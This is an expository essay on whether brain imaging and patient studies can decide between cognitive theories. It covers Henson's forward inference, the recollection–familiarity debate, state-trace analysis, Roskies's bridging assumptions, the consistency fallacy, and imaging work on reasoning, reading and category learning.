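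Coltheart's 2006 article cited this reinterpretation as a reason to doubt the original example. Henson replied that the new theory was not the single-process theory he had started with. It contains two processes, although only one is specific to memory. Henson was correct, and the forward inference was partly right, because Remember and Know judgements do seem to differ in more than memory strength. But the debate was about how many memory processes there are. The 1999 result was improbable if people use only memory strength, and fairly probable on both the dual-process theory and the theory with added monitoring. It therefore gave good reason to reject a very simple single-process theory, but not to favour two memory processes over one.

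The monitoring explanation was specific enough to predict the result of a new experiment, and the prediction was correct. This distinguishes it from the common objection to imaging studies that one condition was simply "more difficult" than the other. Henson thinks an alternative explanation deserves attention only if researchers can vary its supposed cause while keeping the process of interest constant. Poor accuracy and slow responses don't show that difficulty caused a difference in brain activity, since the process of interest may itself have made people slower.

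Henson gives a similar answer to the worry that any two conditions people can tell apart must produce some difference in the brain. Somebody asked him whether different activity for pictures of Chinese and Japanese food would mean that the brain has a separate process for each cuisine. He replied that a researcher would go on to test other explanations. The pictures might differ in colour or shape, for instance, and the researcher could test that by showing people the names of the dishes instead.

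### Looking inside the medial temporal lobe

By 2006, Henson had stopped relying on the frontal region and instead cited later studies of the medial temporal lobe, deep in the side of the brain, that had controlled for decision processes. The hippocampus, together with areas of the parietal lobe and posterior cingulate, became more active when people recollected something. The perirhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, became less active as items grew more familiar, and did not seem to be influenced by factors that affect decisions, such as confidence. Henson argued that these findings favoured a theory with two memory processes, even over the theory with added monitoring.

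However, a single process could also produce opposite changes in two regions. Suppose activity in the hippocampus is 1, 1 and 3 for new, familiar and recollected words, while activity in the perirhinal cortex is 3, 2 and 1. The hippocampus seems to respond only to recollection and the perirhinal cortex to familiarity. But differences in a single memory strength would explain both patterns if only strong memories excite the hippocampus and any increase in strength reduces perirhinal activity. To exclude this explanation, researchers would need a condition that breaks the opposite ordering of activity in the two regions.

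Henson's later assessment is consistent with this criticism. In the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Scientific Background*, an account of his group's research, he writes that early fMRI studies could not separate the functions of the hippocampus and the perirhinal cortex, at least by the criteria he had proposed. He thinks his group's scanning experiments generally supported the distinction between recollection and familiarity, but calls the data "far from conclusive".

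Earlier findings were also mixed. *Medial temporal lobe activation during encoding and retrieval of novel face-name pairs* (2004), an fMRI study, contrasts two earlier experiments. In one, activity during the memory test differed little between Remember and Know judgements anywhere in the medial temporal lobe, while in the other, the hippocampus was more active for Remember judgements. The Remember/Know task is also awkward to use in a scanner, according to the same article, because it can turn into a simple rating of confidence unless people answer in two steps.

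### The objection from memory strength

Larry Squire, John Wixted and Robert Clark made a broader version of this point in 2007. People tend to say "Remember" about strong memories and "Know" about weak ones, so comparing the two judgements also compares strong memories with weak ones. Greater hippocampal activity for Remember judgements might therefore have nothing to do with recollection itself.

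Researchers can separate the two explanations by measuring the strength and type of memory independently. *A Guide to Designing a Memory fMRI Paradigm for Pre-surgical Evaluation* describes a study by Smith and colleagues that did this. Volunteers rated each word on a scale from 1 (definitely new) to 20 (definitely old). If they thought a word was old, they also reported whether they had recollected it, found it familiar or guessed. They were to report recollection only if they could describe something specific about studying the word. Researchers can then compare recollected and familiar words that people were equally sure about. If the hippocampus is just as active for both, its activity probably reflects memory strength.

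*Recollection, familiarity, and content-sensitivity in lateral parietal cortex* describes another approach. Volunteers could either say that they remembered an item or rate their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers looked for voxels that were more active for Remember responses than for the confidence ratings, and excluded any whose activity rose significantly with confidence. The remaining voxels included an area of the left parietal lobe around the angular gyrus.

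This is a better test than a plain comparison of Remember and Know, but on its own it can't rule out a single quantity. A region whose signal stays flat across all four ratings and then jumps for Remember might respond only to very strong memories. Its signal is still monotonic, because it never falls as strength increases. The exclusion step also treats a failure to detect an increase as if there had been none, the mistake Henson warned about with thresholded maps. The researchers then tested for activity that was not monotonic across the judgements, which is more relevant to the dispute.

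Wixted and Mickes (2013), in *On the Relationship Between fMRI and Theories of Cognition*, think fMRI can contribute to cognitive theory when researchers design an experiment to test what a particular theory predicts. But many studies aim to find out what role a brain region plays, and use a cognitive theory to interpret its activity. Such an interpretation can be no better than the theory behind it. For example, suppose researchers assume that Remember judgements reflect recollection, and then find that the hippocampus is active during them. They have learned something about the hippocampus only if their assumption, which they haven't tested, is true.

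This rule doesn't count against forward inference, which starts from opposing theories. The objection from memory strength doesn't apply to every possible result either. Differences in a single memory strength can't produce a reversed association, however large the gap in strength between Remember and Know, and however sharply a region responds to strong memories. Dual-process theorists therefore needed to find a reversed association to answer the objection.

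### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis applies this reasoning to any number of conditions. The researcher plots one point for each condition, with one region's activity on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. If activity in both regions depends monotonically on a single quantity, the points will lie on a line, straight or curved, that only rises or only falls. The mirror image gives the points (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), which fall steadily. The reversed association gives (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), which rise and then fall. With real data, it is hard to tell whether a bend in the line is more than noise, and in 2011 Henson wrote that researchers had not yet fully established the statistical methods for this.

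Henson and his colleagues obtained suitable data from patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Staresina, Fell and colleagues (2012), in *Memory signals are temporally dissociated within and across human hippocampus*, gave these patients a recognition task and scanned healthy volunteers with fMRI during the same task. A conventional analysis of the scans did not distinguish the roles of the hippocampus and perirhinal cortex in familiarity. Electrodes track neural activity much faster than fMRI, which measures blood flow, and the electrode recordings showed differences in the timing of the memory signals.

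*Using state-trace analysis to dissociate the functions of the human hippocampus* (Staresina, Fell and colleagues, 2013) then compared how strongly the hippocampus and the perirhinal cortex responded to a test item when people made different kinds of memory judgement. Ranking the judgements by activity gave a different order in each region, so plotting one region's activity against the other's did not produce a monotonic line. Staresina and colleagues concluded that the two regions together perform at least two different functions, and formally rejected the idea that both follow memory strength. In the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit account, Henson calls this the first "definitive evidence" of more than one memory process across these regions.

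The result answers the memory-strength objection much better than the earlier scans did, but it doesn't identify the two functions as recollection and familiarity. The frontal result from 1999 also reflected two processes, and one of them turned out to be checking. A similar explanation seems less likely here because damage to the medial temporal lobe is known to impair memory, but this argument relies on knowing what the regions do, which forward inference was supposed to avoid. Henson wrote in 2006 that forward inferences are more valuable when the regions involved also fit other evidence, such as the effects of brain damage.

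By Henson's own reasoning about networks, the two functions may not be located in the hippocampus and the perirhinal cortex. The two regions could perform the same operation on inputs that differ because of earlier processing. That would still count against the view that both regions receive and pass on only a single memory strength.

### Patients and recent reviews

If recollection and familiarity depend on different regions, damage to one region should affect one kind of memory more than the other. Andrew Yonelinas and other dual-process theorists have looked for patients with such selective damage. *Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe* (2025), a first-person review of this work, describes a patient known as NB. Surgeons had removed her left perirhinal cortex to treat epilepsy but kept the hippocampus intact. In some tests, researchers made her answer very quickly. Familiarity becomes available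 sooner than recollection, so people should rely on it more when they have little time.

*Functional Specialization of the Medial Temporal Lobes in Human Recognition Memory* reports on a similar patient, MH, who had damage to the perirhinal cortex that seemed to spare the hippocampus. His familiarity was impaired but his recollection was not. Patients whose damage seemed limited to the hippocampus did worse than MH on recollection and better on familiarity, though their familiarity was still worse than healthy people's.

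These scores form a reversed association. Healthy people score highest on familiarity, the hippocampal patients second and MH lowest. If one quantity determined both scores, the hippocampal patients would also fall between the others on recollection, but they do worse than both. However, the comparison depends heavily on one patient, and on how researchers calculate separate scores for recollection and familiarity from people's answers.

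The study also complicates the idea that familiarity depends on the perirhinal cortex. When the researchers compared the extent of damage across all the patients, the volume of the hippocampus predicted recollection, as expected. But familiarity was related to the volume of the parahippocampal cortex, another neighbouring area, rather than the perirhinal cortex. The researchers still regard their data as the most compelling evidence from patients so far for the dual-process theory, though evidence that there are two processes can be stronger than evidence about where they take place.

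*Role of the Primate Perirhinal Cortex in Memory and Emotional Regulation* (2026), a review of work on humans and other animals, links the perirhinal cortex to familiarity and the hippocampus to recollection, partly because selective hippocampal damage spared familiarity in some patients. The impaired familiarity of the hippocampal patients in the study of MH doesn't fit this pattern well, unless they had undetected damage elsewhere, which the researchers consider possible. According to the 2025 review, nobody has yet tested whether hippocampal damage selectively disrupts recollection in monkeys, as it does in rats.

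Recent reviews thus lean towards two processes, but some of Henson's own work supports a single process. With Chris Berry and David Shanks, he built a model in which one memory signal drives both recognition and priming, the tendency to process something more easily after encountering it before. With separate random noise added for each task, the model reproduced many results that others had taken as evidence for two kinds of memory. In the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's account, he says that formal comparisons on these tasks still favour the single-process model, although a much larger study gave better evidence for more than one memory factor. He considers the neuroimaging data more consistent with several memory signals, but adds that several brain signals may correspond to one psychological process. For instance, repetition might make a word easier to process at several stages,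 and people might experience all of this as familiarity.

A single-process theorist can make a similar point about recollection. Henson observed in 2006 that the theory of a single scale of strength is strictly a theory of how people decide. It allows the brain to retrieve different kinds of information, as long as people combine them into one quantity before they answer. A theorist who holds this view can accept everything that Staresina and colleagues found. Their result counts only against a theory that retrieval itself yields a single quantity.

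## How can a theory stated in psychological terms predict brain activity?

The recordings from the hippocampus and perirhinal cortex are evidence against a single memory strength only if people use the same regions for the same process within one experiment. Neither theory of recognition memory contains this assumption, which Henson calls weak systematicity. Roskies argues that researchers will always have to add a similar assumption, because a purely psychological theory implies nothing about brain activity.

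A theory stated in psychological terms can refer only to inputs, outputs and functions, so it can logically imply only claims about those. An imaging result is about where in the brain activity rose or fell. For example, the theory that readers look up a word's meaning before they pronounce it doesn't refer to any part of the brain, so it cannot imply that the left temporal lobe will or won't be active. No experiment could therefore meet Coltheart's 2006 criterion if the criterion is taken literally.

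Roskies doesn't think Coltheart meant to set an impossible task. If he had, he could have given this short argument instead of answering his critics' examples one by one. She proposes letting researchers combine each theory with a bridging assumption. For example, they might assume that region R is active when people perform function F and inactive otherwise. If a task involves F according to one theory but not its rival, the first theory then predicts activity in R and the second predicts none.

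Roskies also offers a general version that requires no map of the brain. Activity in the same structures is evidence that people are using the same functions, and activity in different structures is evidence of different functions. This evidence raises our confidence but doesn't guarantee the conclusion. Roskies thinks her principle follows naturally from the systematic mapping that Coltheart said he accepted, but it goes a little further. If every function moved between two regions according to a fixed rule, the mapping would be systematic, but activity in different regions would be much weaker evidence of different functions.

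### Two disputed examples

Carlo Umiltà's example from the *Cortex* forum concerned attention. People can choose to attend to something (endogenous attention), or a sudden flash can capture their attention (exogenous attention). One theory holds that a single cognitive system governs both kinds, and the other holds that each has its own system. Umiltà argued that imaging had revealed two different brain networks, and that this favoured separate systems.

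Coltheart objected that Umiltà had not described the components of either system. He also pointed out that Umiltà could have replaced "cognitive system" with "brain system" throughout his paper without changing anything else. Coltheart concluded that these were theories about the brain. Roskies compares this argument to complaining that a sentence about whales is really about octopuses because it would be about octopuses if someone swapped the word.

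She is right that the swap doesn't change what Umiltà's original theories were about. But it does show that he inferred separate cognitive systems from separate brain networks without stating the assumption that connects them. Roskies states that assumption and rewords the theories so that they differ on whether the two kinds of attention share functional components. Separate networks then favour the theory on which the two kinds share fewer components.

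It isn't certain that the networks were separate. Several imaging studies from 1999 to 2004 had found no distinct mechanisms for the two kinds of attention, although they hadn't distinguished the brain's response to the cue from its response to the target that followed. Roskies assumes in her argument that Umiltà's data were sound, and she notes that Coltheart never said whether they convinced him.

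John Jonides's example concerned working memory, which holds information for a short time while people use it. Smith and Jonides (1997) had studied it with imaging and behavioural experiments. *Neuroimaging analyses of human working memory* (Smith and Jonides, 1998) reviewed this research and linked the storage of verbal information to the left posterior parietal cortex, and its silent rehearsal to speech areas in the left hemisphere. Jonides took the differences between verbal and spatial tasks as evidence that the two kinds of information have separate working-memory systems.

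Coltheart replied that the theory of separate systems didn't predict this result. He argued that the theory would also have survived if the same regions had been active in both tasks, so no result could have contradicted it. He accepted that the data favoured separate *brain* systems over a single one, but considered this irrelevant to psychology. Roskies uses this concession as a premise and argues that, given her general principle, separate brain systems are a reason to believe in separate cognitive systems.

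However, Coltheart also said that nobody had defended a single system for verbal and spatial information, and Roskies does not answer this objection. The example therefore shows how imaging could favour one theory over another, but not that it had helped with a real dispute. Roskies nevertheless concludes that researchers have already met the revised challenge. Because the Jonides case involved no real rival theory, her conclusion depends on Umiltà's data, which she took as given.

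### How much a doubtful assumption weakens the evidence

A researcher doesn't have to be certain of a bridging assumption to learn something from a scan. Let *s* be the researcher's credence that the assumption holds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that if it holds, a finding has a probability of 0.8 under theory A and 0.1 under theory B. If it fails, the finding has nothing to do with the dispute and has a probability of 0.4 under both. The likelihood ratio in favour of A is then

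(0.8*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*)) / (0.1*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*)).

| Credence in the assumption (*s*) | Probability of the finding under A | Probability under B | Ratio for A if the finding occurs | Ratio for B if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who began with even odds and was certain of the assumption would be 89% confident in A after the finding. With *s* at 0.5, the same person would be 71% confident. So the finding is still some evidence for A even when the assumption is as likely to fail as to hold.

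But even small doubts about the assumption weaken the evidence noticeably. Reducing *s* from 1 to 0.9 cuts the ratio by more than a quarter, because the finding is so improbable under B that even a slight chance of the assumption failing accounts for much of its total probability. Better experiments can't fully compensate. If the finding were impossible under B whenever the assumption held, it would refute B with *s* at 1, but with *s* at 0.9 the ratio would be only 0.76 to 0.04, or 19.

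The calculation treats *s* as independent of which theory is true. This is unrealistic if researchers worked out what a region does by interpreting earlier scans in terms of theory A. If B is true, they probably misread those scans, so the bridging assumption is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the assumption has a probability of 0.9 if A is true but only 0.2 if B is. The finding then has a probability of 0.76 under A and 0.34 under B, and the ratio falls from 5.8 to 2.2. The best bridging assumptions therefore come from research that does not depend on either theory.

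### How the assumption can fail

Roskies thinks the most extreme possibility, that there is no systematic mapping, is plainly false. A general-purpose computer can run almost any program on the same hardware, but damage to a small part of the brain often disrupts one ability and spares others. If there were no mapping, *s* would be 0 and scans would be useless for choosing between theories, but Coltheart didn't believe this either.

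A mapping might also exist only at a scale too fine for the scanner. Two processes could then use separate networks inside the same voxels and look identical in the scan. Roskies replies that the brain is organised at many scales, including large ones. Researchers have even recovered some information finer than a voxel. They worked out the tilt of a striped image from the pattern of activity across the visual cortex, although the groups of cells that prefer different tilts are less than a millimetre across. But Roskies admits that they relied on prior knowledge of how this area is organised, and researchers rarely have such knowledge for the processes in a disputed theory.

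Larger regions can have several functions too. *The morphospace of the brain-cognition organisation* gives working memory, spatial attention and language as examples of functions with overlapping patterns of activity. Researchers can investigate an overlap with fMRI adaptation. They have people do one task until the response in a region declines, and then switch them to another. If the response stays low, the two tasks probably use the same neurons, and if it recovers, they probably use different neurons in the same region. The method works only if researchers can find tasks that separate the functions.

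Even when two tasks use the same neurons, it may be unclear what they have in common. Bergeron's *Functional independence and cognitive architecture* distinguishes the operations a brain system performs from what people use it for. Broca's area contributes to speech, music and handling objects, perhaps by performing one operation, such as arranging items in sequence, on different kinds of input. A theory that language and music share this operation and a theory that they use separate knowledge could both be true. To use the overlap as evidence, a researcher would first have to find theories that disagree about the operation itself.

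The opposite problem is redundancy, in which different regions do the same job. In the primary visual cortex, many similar groups of neurons seem to perform the same computation on different parts of the visual field. Coltheart could say that endogenous and exogenous attention likewise involve identical operations in different circuits. Roskies replies that the objection depends on how likely this is, not on whether it is possible. For instance, she thinks that if two networks performed exactly the same computation, people would be unlikely to use one before practising a movement and the other afterwards.

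Redundancy mostly weakens the evidence from finding activity in different regions, and shared tissue mostly weakens the evidence from finding it in the same region. Suppose theory A says that two tasks involve different processes, theory B says that they involve the same one, and the scans show activity in different regions. If the bridging assumption fails because of redundancy, this finding might have a probability of, say, 0.8 under both theories. With *s* at 0.5, the ratio for A is then only about 1.8. If the assumption fails because different processes share tissue, the finding might have a probability of just 0.05 under both theories, and the ratio for A is about 5.7. If the scans instead show activity in the same region, the ratio for B is about 2.8 when redundancy is the problem and about 1.6 when shared tissue is.

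People may also differ in which brain structures perform which functions. In *Beyond the Platonic Brain*, Viola (2020) criticises the common practice of setting these differences aside to build one model meant to represent almost everybody. If half the volunteers perform a process in one region and half in another, the group average will show activity in both, and a single process may look like two.

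The last possibility Roskies considers is that the mapping exists, but only for functions that don't interest cognitive psychologists. She answers that functions come at many levels, from whole tasks down to the operations of small networks, and that psychology isn't limited to one of them. It would also be unfair to call a function uninteresting just because a scanner can detect it.

This answer works against a general dismissal of imaging, but the problem can still arise in individual disputes. For example, even a perfect map of the stages of word production wouldn't decide between the theories Page discussed, because they differ on how information flows between those stages. Here *s* is 1, but the finding is equally probable under both theories, so the ratio is also 1.

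Roskies repeatedly puts the burden of proof on people who deny that imaging can help. That seems right for people who think it never can, but a researcher who claims that a particular scan favours theory A is claiming a particular ratio and must defend the assumption behind it. Roskies herself complains that imaging papers rarely discuss their assumptions and often draw sloppy inferences.

### The consistency fallacy

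Coltheart's objection to Jonides was that no result could have contradicted the theory. In *Confirmation, refutation and the evidence of fMRI*, Mole and Klein (2010) used the name "consistency fallacy" for the error of counting a result as support for a theory that no possible result of the experiment would have contradicted. In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?*, Coltheart wrote that researchers who use imaging to test a theory must avoid this fallacy by showing that their experiment could have produced a result inconsistent with the theory.

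A researcher might believe that people solve moral dilemmas by weighing up emotions, scan people solving them, and find activity in a region linked to emotion. If the region had been inactive, the researcher might have said that the emotions were too weak to detect. In that case the scan did not test the theory, because the researcher would have kept it whatever the result.

But Coltheart's condition is too strong if "inconsistent" means that a result would refute the theory. Chatham (2013), in *The consistency fallacy and failures of theory embellishment*, points out that data can count for or against a theory that makes no prediction, as long as its rival makes one. Suppose theory A makes no prediction about whether a region will be active, and so gives activity a probability of 0.5, while theory B gives it 0.9. If the region is inactive, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 to 0.1, or 5 in favour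 of A. If the region is active, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 in favour of B.

A better rule is that a result supports a theory over its rival only if the opposite result would have supported the rival. Any result that favours A over B passes this test, because if a result is more probable under A than under B, its absence is less probable under A. Jonides's example passes once researchers add a bridging assumption and a rival theory. With the numbers in the table and *s* at 0.9, activity in different regions would favour separate memory systems by 5.8 to 1, and the lack of a difference would favour a single system by 3.6 to 1. Coltheart was right that shared regions wouldn't have *refuted* separate systems, but they would have been evidence against them.

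### The dispute in 2013

Mather, Cacioppo and Kanwisher (2013) replied to Coltheart in the same journal issue, in *How fMRI Can Inform Cognitive Theories*. By their account, he thought imaging could inform a theory only if a process takes place in only one region and that region does nothing else. They argued that this requirement is too strict. In terms of the table, it requires an *s* of 1 and a region that never gives a false signal, but much weaker assumptions still yield a ratio above 1.

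Their best example is a 1999 experiment by O'Craven, Downing and Kanwisher about whether attention selects a location, a feature such as motion, or a whole object. Volunteers saw a transparent face over a house, with one of the two moving, and sometimes had to attend only to the direction of motion. Earlier research had found one brain area that responds strongly to faces and another that does so to places, including houses.

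If attention selects locations, the face and the house should benefit equally, since they are in the same place. If it selects features, only activity related to motion should increase. But if it selects objects, attending to the motion of a house should also increase activity in the place area, even though the volunteers don't need to think about the house itself. The researchers found this last pattern. The bridging assumption, that the place area responds more to houses than to faces, came from experiments unrelated to these theories. It is therefore highly credible, and its credibility depends little on which theory is true.

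Mather and colleagues present this as a case in which imaging informed theories that made no predictions about brain regions. Coltheart could accept that description, because he had said that researchers must supplement a cognitive theory with proposals about the brain before testing it with imaging. Here the supplement specifies where to look for the information that, according to the theory, people process. The two sides disagree about how often a good supplement is available. Coltheart claimed that there was no evidence that any form of brain activity is a sign of a particular cognitive operation, while Mather and colleagues think that many experiments have confirmed the specialised roles of a few regions.

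Some of their other examples are weaker. In a study of honesty by Greene and Paxton, people who behaved honestly when they could have cheated showed no more activity in regions associated with self-control than people who had no chance to cheat. Mather and colleagues take this as evidence that honest people weren't actively resisting temptation. But fMRI's failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there was none.

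Imaging can also help generate theories. Scans showed that similar networks are active when people remember the past and imagine the future. Because older adults have impairments in these networks, researchers predicted that they would imagine the future in less detail, and found that they did. Imaging was useful in suggesting this prediction, but the test was behavioural.

Mather and colleagues also discuss how rarely researchers have used imaging to test theories. They cite a survey, co-authored by Coltheart and Umiltà, of fMRI studies published in eight journals between 2007 and 2011. In the survey, 89% of the studies aimed to locate processes and 11% aimed to test a theory. About half of the theory-testing studies committed the consistency fallacy, according to the survey. Mather and colleagues answer that behavioural research has a poor record too. Greenwald reviewed 13 prominent controversies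 in psychology and judged that only one had been clearly resolved, and Mather and colleagues credit neuroimaging with resolving it. However, one of the two studies they cite for this used magnetic stimulation to interfere with brain activity rather than recording it.

### Patients and scans

Psychologists used dissociations to separate cognitive processes long before they had brain scanners. A dissociation is a finding that something affects one measure and not another, or affects the two differently. If one patient can recognise objects but not faces, and another can recognise faces but not objects, researchers call the pattern a double dissociation. Each ability then seems to need at least one component that the other doesn't, which is the usual conclusion and one Bergeron describes as an inference to the best explanation. However, systems without separable components can sometimes produce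 the same pattern when damaged in different ways.

A double dissociation doesn't rule out a theory on which two tasks use mostly the same mechanisms. Chater, in *How much can we learn from double dissociations?*, considers mechanisms that overlap almost completely. If two tasks each involve ten steps and share nine, damage to the remaining step of each task could still produce a perfect double dissociation.

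In *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* (2012), the philosopher Edouard Machery compares these arguments with the inferences from function to structure that researchers draw from scans, including Henson's forward inference. He concludes that the inferences from scans give less justification for their conclusions.

One good reason to expect this is that a patient's result is about performance, so researchers don't need to assume anything about where a process takes place or how it affects blood flow. Another is that impaired performance after damage shows that the task depends on what was damaged, whereas a region can be active without contributing to the task. Suppose faces make people think of names, and objects don't. A scan might then show a region that is more active for faces but has no role in recognising them, and a researcher could mistake this activity for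 a separate recognition process. Damage to that region would leave face recognition intact. Mather and colleagues accept that fMRI alone cannot establish whether a region plays a causal role.

But patients aren't always the better source. Researchers who scan healthy volunteers don't have to worry that damage has reorganised the brain, and they can look for reversed associations more easily. Machery's comparison is a reason to expect lower likelihood ratios from scans, but these can still be above 1.

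### Estimating the mapping

Researchers can also test a bridging assumption instead of relying on intuition. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* describes a method in which experts list the processes involved in each of many tasks, and a statistical model learns how those processes relate to activity across the brain. The model then predicts the activity for a task it was not trained on, using only the experts' list for that task. The predictions succeeded within and across individuals, and for some tasks they accounted for nearly all of the variation that any model could explain.

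This could help researchers test cognitive theories, which rarely predict where activity will occur but nearly always predict which processes a task involves. If two theories list different processes for a task, researchers could give the model each list and see which predicted map was closer to the real one. The model's success on other tasks would give them some basis for choosing *s*.

The method's weak point is the experts' lists, because experts who already favour theory A may describe the training tasks in its terms, and the model will then learn a mapping that suits A. Researchers could check this by having supporters of each theory separately describe all the tasks, and comparing how well the two resulting models predict new scans. The method also can't distinguish theories that involve the same processes and differ only in how those processes interact, as the theories of word production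 do.

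## Has neural evidence decided any debate about cognition since 2006?

Coltheart and Umiltà, who had disagreed in the *Cortex* forum in 2006, later helped count how often researchers had used imaging to test a cognitive theory. *Using functional neuroimaging to test theories of cognition* (Tressoldi, Sella and colleagues, 2012) reported the figures, which Mather and colleagues later cited. By those figures, only about one study in 18 tested a theory and avoided the consistency fallacy.

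The survey has the word "selective" in its subtitle, so the share may be different in other journals. It also counts researchers' aims rather than their results. A study can avoid the consistency fallacy and still find something that two theories make equally probable, and a study designed only to locate a process might produce evidence that favours one theory.

Naor, Ben-Ze'ev and Okon-Singer (2014), in *The modern search for the Holy Grail*, think neural evidence has decided a debate about happiness. Aristotle distinguished pleasure from living well, but Kashdan and colleagues argue that the two overlap and may depend on mechanisms that work together. Naor and colleagues count studies that located pleasure in particular brain regions as evidence for Aristotle's distinction, because similar activity for both kinds of happiness might have led to a different conclusion. But they also say few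 studies have examined living well. Until researchers measure both in the same way, mapping pleasure can't show whether the two overlap, so these studies have done little to weaken Kashdan's view.

### Theories of reasoning

In *Brain imaging, forward inference, and theories of reasoning*, Heit (2015) examined research on reasoning in more detail. Psychologists distinguish deduction, in which a conclusion must follow from the premises, from induction, in which the premises only make it more probable. Some theorists explain both with the same processes. According to mental model theory, for example, people picture the situation the premises describe and look for counterexamples to the conclusion. Dual-process theorists instead propose two processes, a heuristic one that draws on associations and a slower analytic one. Some of them think deduction relies more on the analytic process than induction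 does.

Four imaging studies compared deduction with induction. In three of them, volunteers judged the same arguments in both conditions, and only the question changed. All four found somewhat different patterns of activity for the two tasks. Three found more activity for induction in the left frontal cortex, though not in the same part of it. Heit concludes that these results make a good case for dual-process theories.

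This seems too generous. Extra frontal activity during induction could come from heavier use of a single process, which is why Henson asks for a reversed association. Heit himself mentions that brain activity may differ because people answer "yes" more often in one task. Using the same arguments in both tasks rules out differences in wording, but not in how often people answer "yes". The evidence weakened single-process theories somewhat, but a supporter could reasonably wait for a stricter test.

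Prado and colleagues found a more useful pattern when they compared two kinds of deduction. A conditional argument might start from "if the alarm rang, everyone left", and a relational one from "the lamp is to the left of the book". Part of the left frontal lobe was more active for conditional arguments, while a region towards the back of the right hemisphere was more active for relational ones. Differences in opposite directions are harder to explain by a change in the amount of one process, so this result counts against theories that people reason about both in the same way.

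It is less clear which theory Prado's result supports. Heit points out that researchers should compare all the available theories, and several of them include separate processes for different arguments. Suppose a single-process theory gives Prado's result a probability of 0.1, and two theories with separate processes each give it 0.6. Someone who started with equal confidence in all three would end up with 8% in the single-process theory and 46% in each of the others. Supporters of mental models could also adopt a hybrid version of their theory that includes different processes for different arguments.

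Other studies in Heit's review did not decide between theories. Many of them examined whether people reason with the left or the right hemisphere. Activity on the left seemed to fit mental logic theory, in which people apply formal rules to sentences, and activity on the right seemed to fit mental model theory, in which they form pictures. The results were mixed, and many studies found activity on both sides. Even a clear result would have been hard to use. Knauff and colleagues suggested that activity on the left might fit mental model theory too, because people have to understand the sentences before they can picture anything. If both theories allow activity on the left, the likelihood ratio for finding it is close to 1.

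Studies comparing abstract arguments with concrete ones had a similar problem. Abstract or neutral material produced more activity in the parietal lobes, and in two studies concrete or familiar material produced more in the left temporal lobe. This fits dual-process theories, but single-process theorists could accept it too, because every theory of reasoning has to explain how content affects people's judgements.

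### Processes that imaging suggested

In *The Reasoning Brain*, Goel, Navarrete and colleagues (2017) expect imaging to reduce the number of theories of reasoning, but also to suggest possibilities that behavioural data had not. Cathy Price, a neuroscientist at University College London, thinks imaging has already done this for reading. In *The evolution of cognitive models* (2018), she reviews how imaging has changed the processes that theorists include in their models.

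Most models of reading contain a stage of "orthographic processing", which means processing written text. Price wanted to know whether this stage is specific to text or uses visual processes that also help people recognise objects. In 25 years and more than 50 experiments on reading, she never found a brain area whose activity suggested that it processed only text. The region often called the visual word form area, at the base of the left hemisphere, is more active when people name objects than when they read.

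These findings count more strongly against a reading module that occupies its own patch of cortex than against a reading process with no such location. Price accepts that neurons dedicated to text could lie among others that are not, or that reading could differ from object recognition in how regions communicate. Damage to the visual word form area can still harm reading more than object recognition. She argues that this is because patients can often recognise an object from its overall shape, while many words look alike and readers have to take in several features at once. When researchers measure speed as well as accuracy, they often find that these patients have trouble with objects too.

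In another study, Price and her colleagues found activity that didn't correspond to any stage in the standard models. They presented eight kinds of stimuli, including written and spoken words, invented words, and pictures and sounds of objects. Volunteers either spoke aloud or judged whether each item matched the one before. Part of the left supramarginal gyrus, in the parietal lobe, was more active when people read or repeated familiar words than in any other condition.

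Familiar words were the only items whose sound people could both look up whole and build from parts. The researchers therefore suggested that this region combines the two sources of sound. They formed this new idea about how people read to explain the activity, so they cannot also use the same activity to test it. To favour it over the older models, they would need a new prediction, perhaps about what people can no longer do after damage to this region.

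Imaging also suggests that people have more ways of reading a word than the standard models include. Some volunteers rely more than others on a pathway through the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, even when they read the same words. Price argues that if the traditional models were correct, researchers should be able to match the models' processes to brain responses and use the match to work out which processes a new task involves. But a model could describe the steps of reading correctly even if each step involved several regions and each region contributed to several steps, so the poor match between processes and brain responses counts against the models only if we also assume a fairly simple mapping. Price has shown that imaging can suggest new processes to theorists, but Coltheart had asked whether it could help them choose between existing theories.

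### Comparing brain activity with models of categorisation

A theory is easier to test against recordings when its supporters have written it as a computational model. Such a model calculates internal quantities in producing each response, and researchers can check whether brain activity varies with them. This method suits the debate about how people learn categories. As *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (2020) explains, exemplar theorists think that people remember individual members of a category and compare new items with them. Prototype theorists think that people store a single summary of the category's most typical features.

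Braunlich and Love's *Occipitotemporal Representations Reflect Individual Differences in Conceptual Knowledge* describes a task that researchers have used to compare the two theories. Each item has four visual features, each with two versions, 0 and 1. Category A contains 1000, 1010, 0100, 0010 and 0001, while category B contains 1100, 1001, 0111 and 1111. Volunteers learned these nine items by trial and error, then categorised them in the scanner along with seven new ones. The typical member of A is 0000, which volunteers never saw during training. The typical member of B is 1111, if we settle a tie on the third feature in favour of 1.

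The theories predict that different items will be easy to classify. The item 1000 differs from A's prototype in one feature and 1010 differs in two, so the prototype theory predicts that 1000 will be easier. The exemplar theory predicts the reverse, because 1000 is one feature away from two members of B, while 1010 is at least two away from all of them. Suppose that every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, and people choose A with a probability equal to A's share of the total similarity. The exemplar model then predicts that they will choose A 71% of the time for 1000 and 85% for 1010, while the prototype model predicts 92% and 50%.

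So choices can sometimes separate the theories, but separating them is harder when people pay more attention to some features than others. Someone who ignores the third feature cannot tell 1000 from 1010. For both items, the exemplar model then predicts 78% and the prototype model predicts 77%.

Even in this case, the models differ internally in how they score an item's total similarity to everything a person has stored. In the exemplar model, the total is 3.2 for 1000 and 2.5 for 0000, because 1000 has more close neighbours among the training items. In the prototype model, the total is 0.39 for 1000 and 1.03 for 0000, because 0000 matches a prototype exactly. If researchers found brain activity that followed this total, they could tell which model it fitted better by checking which of the two items produced more activity.

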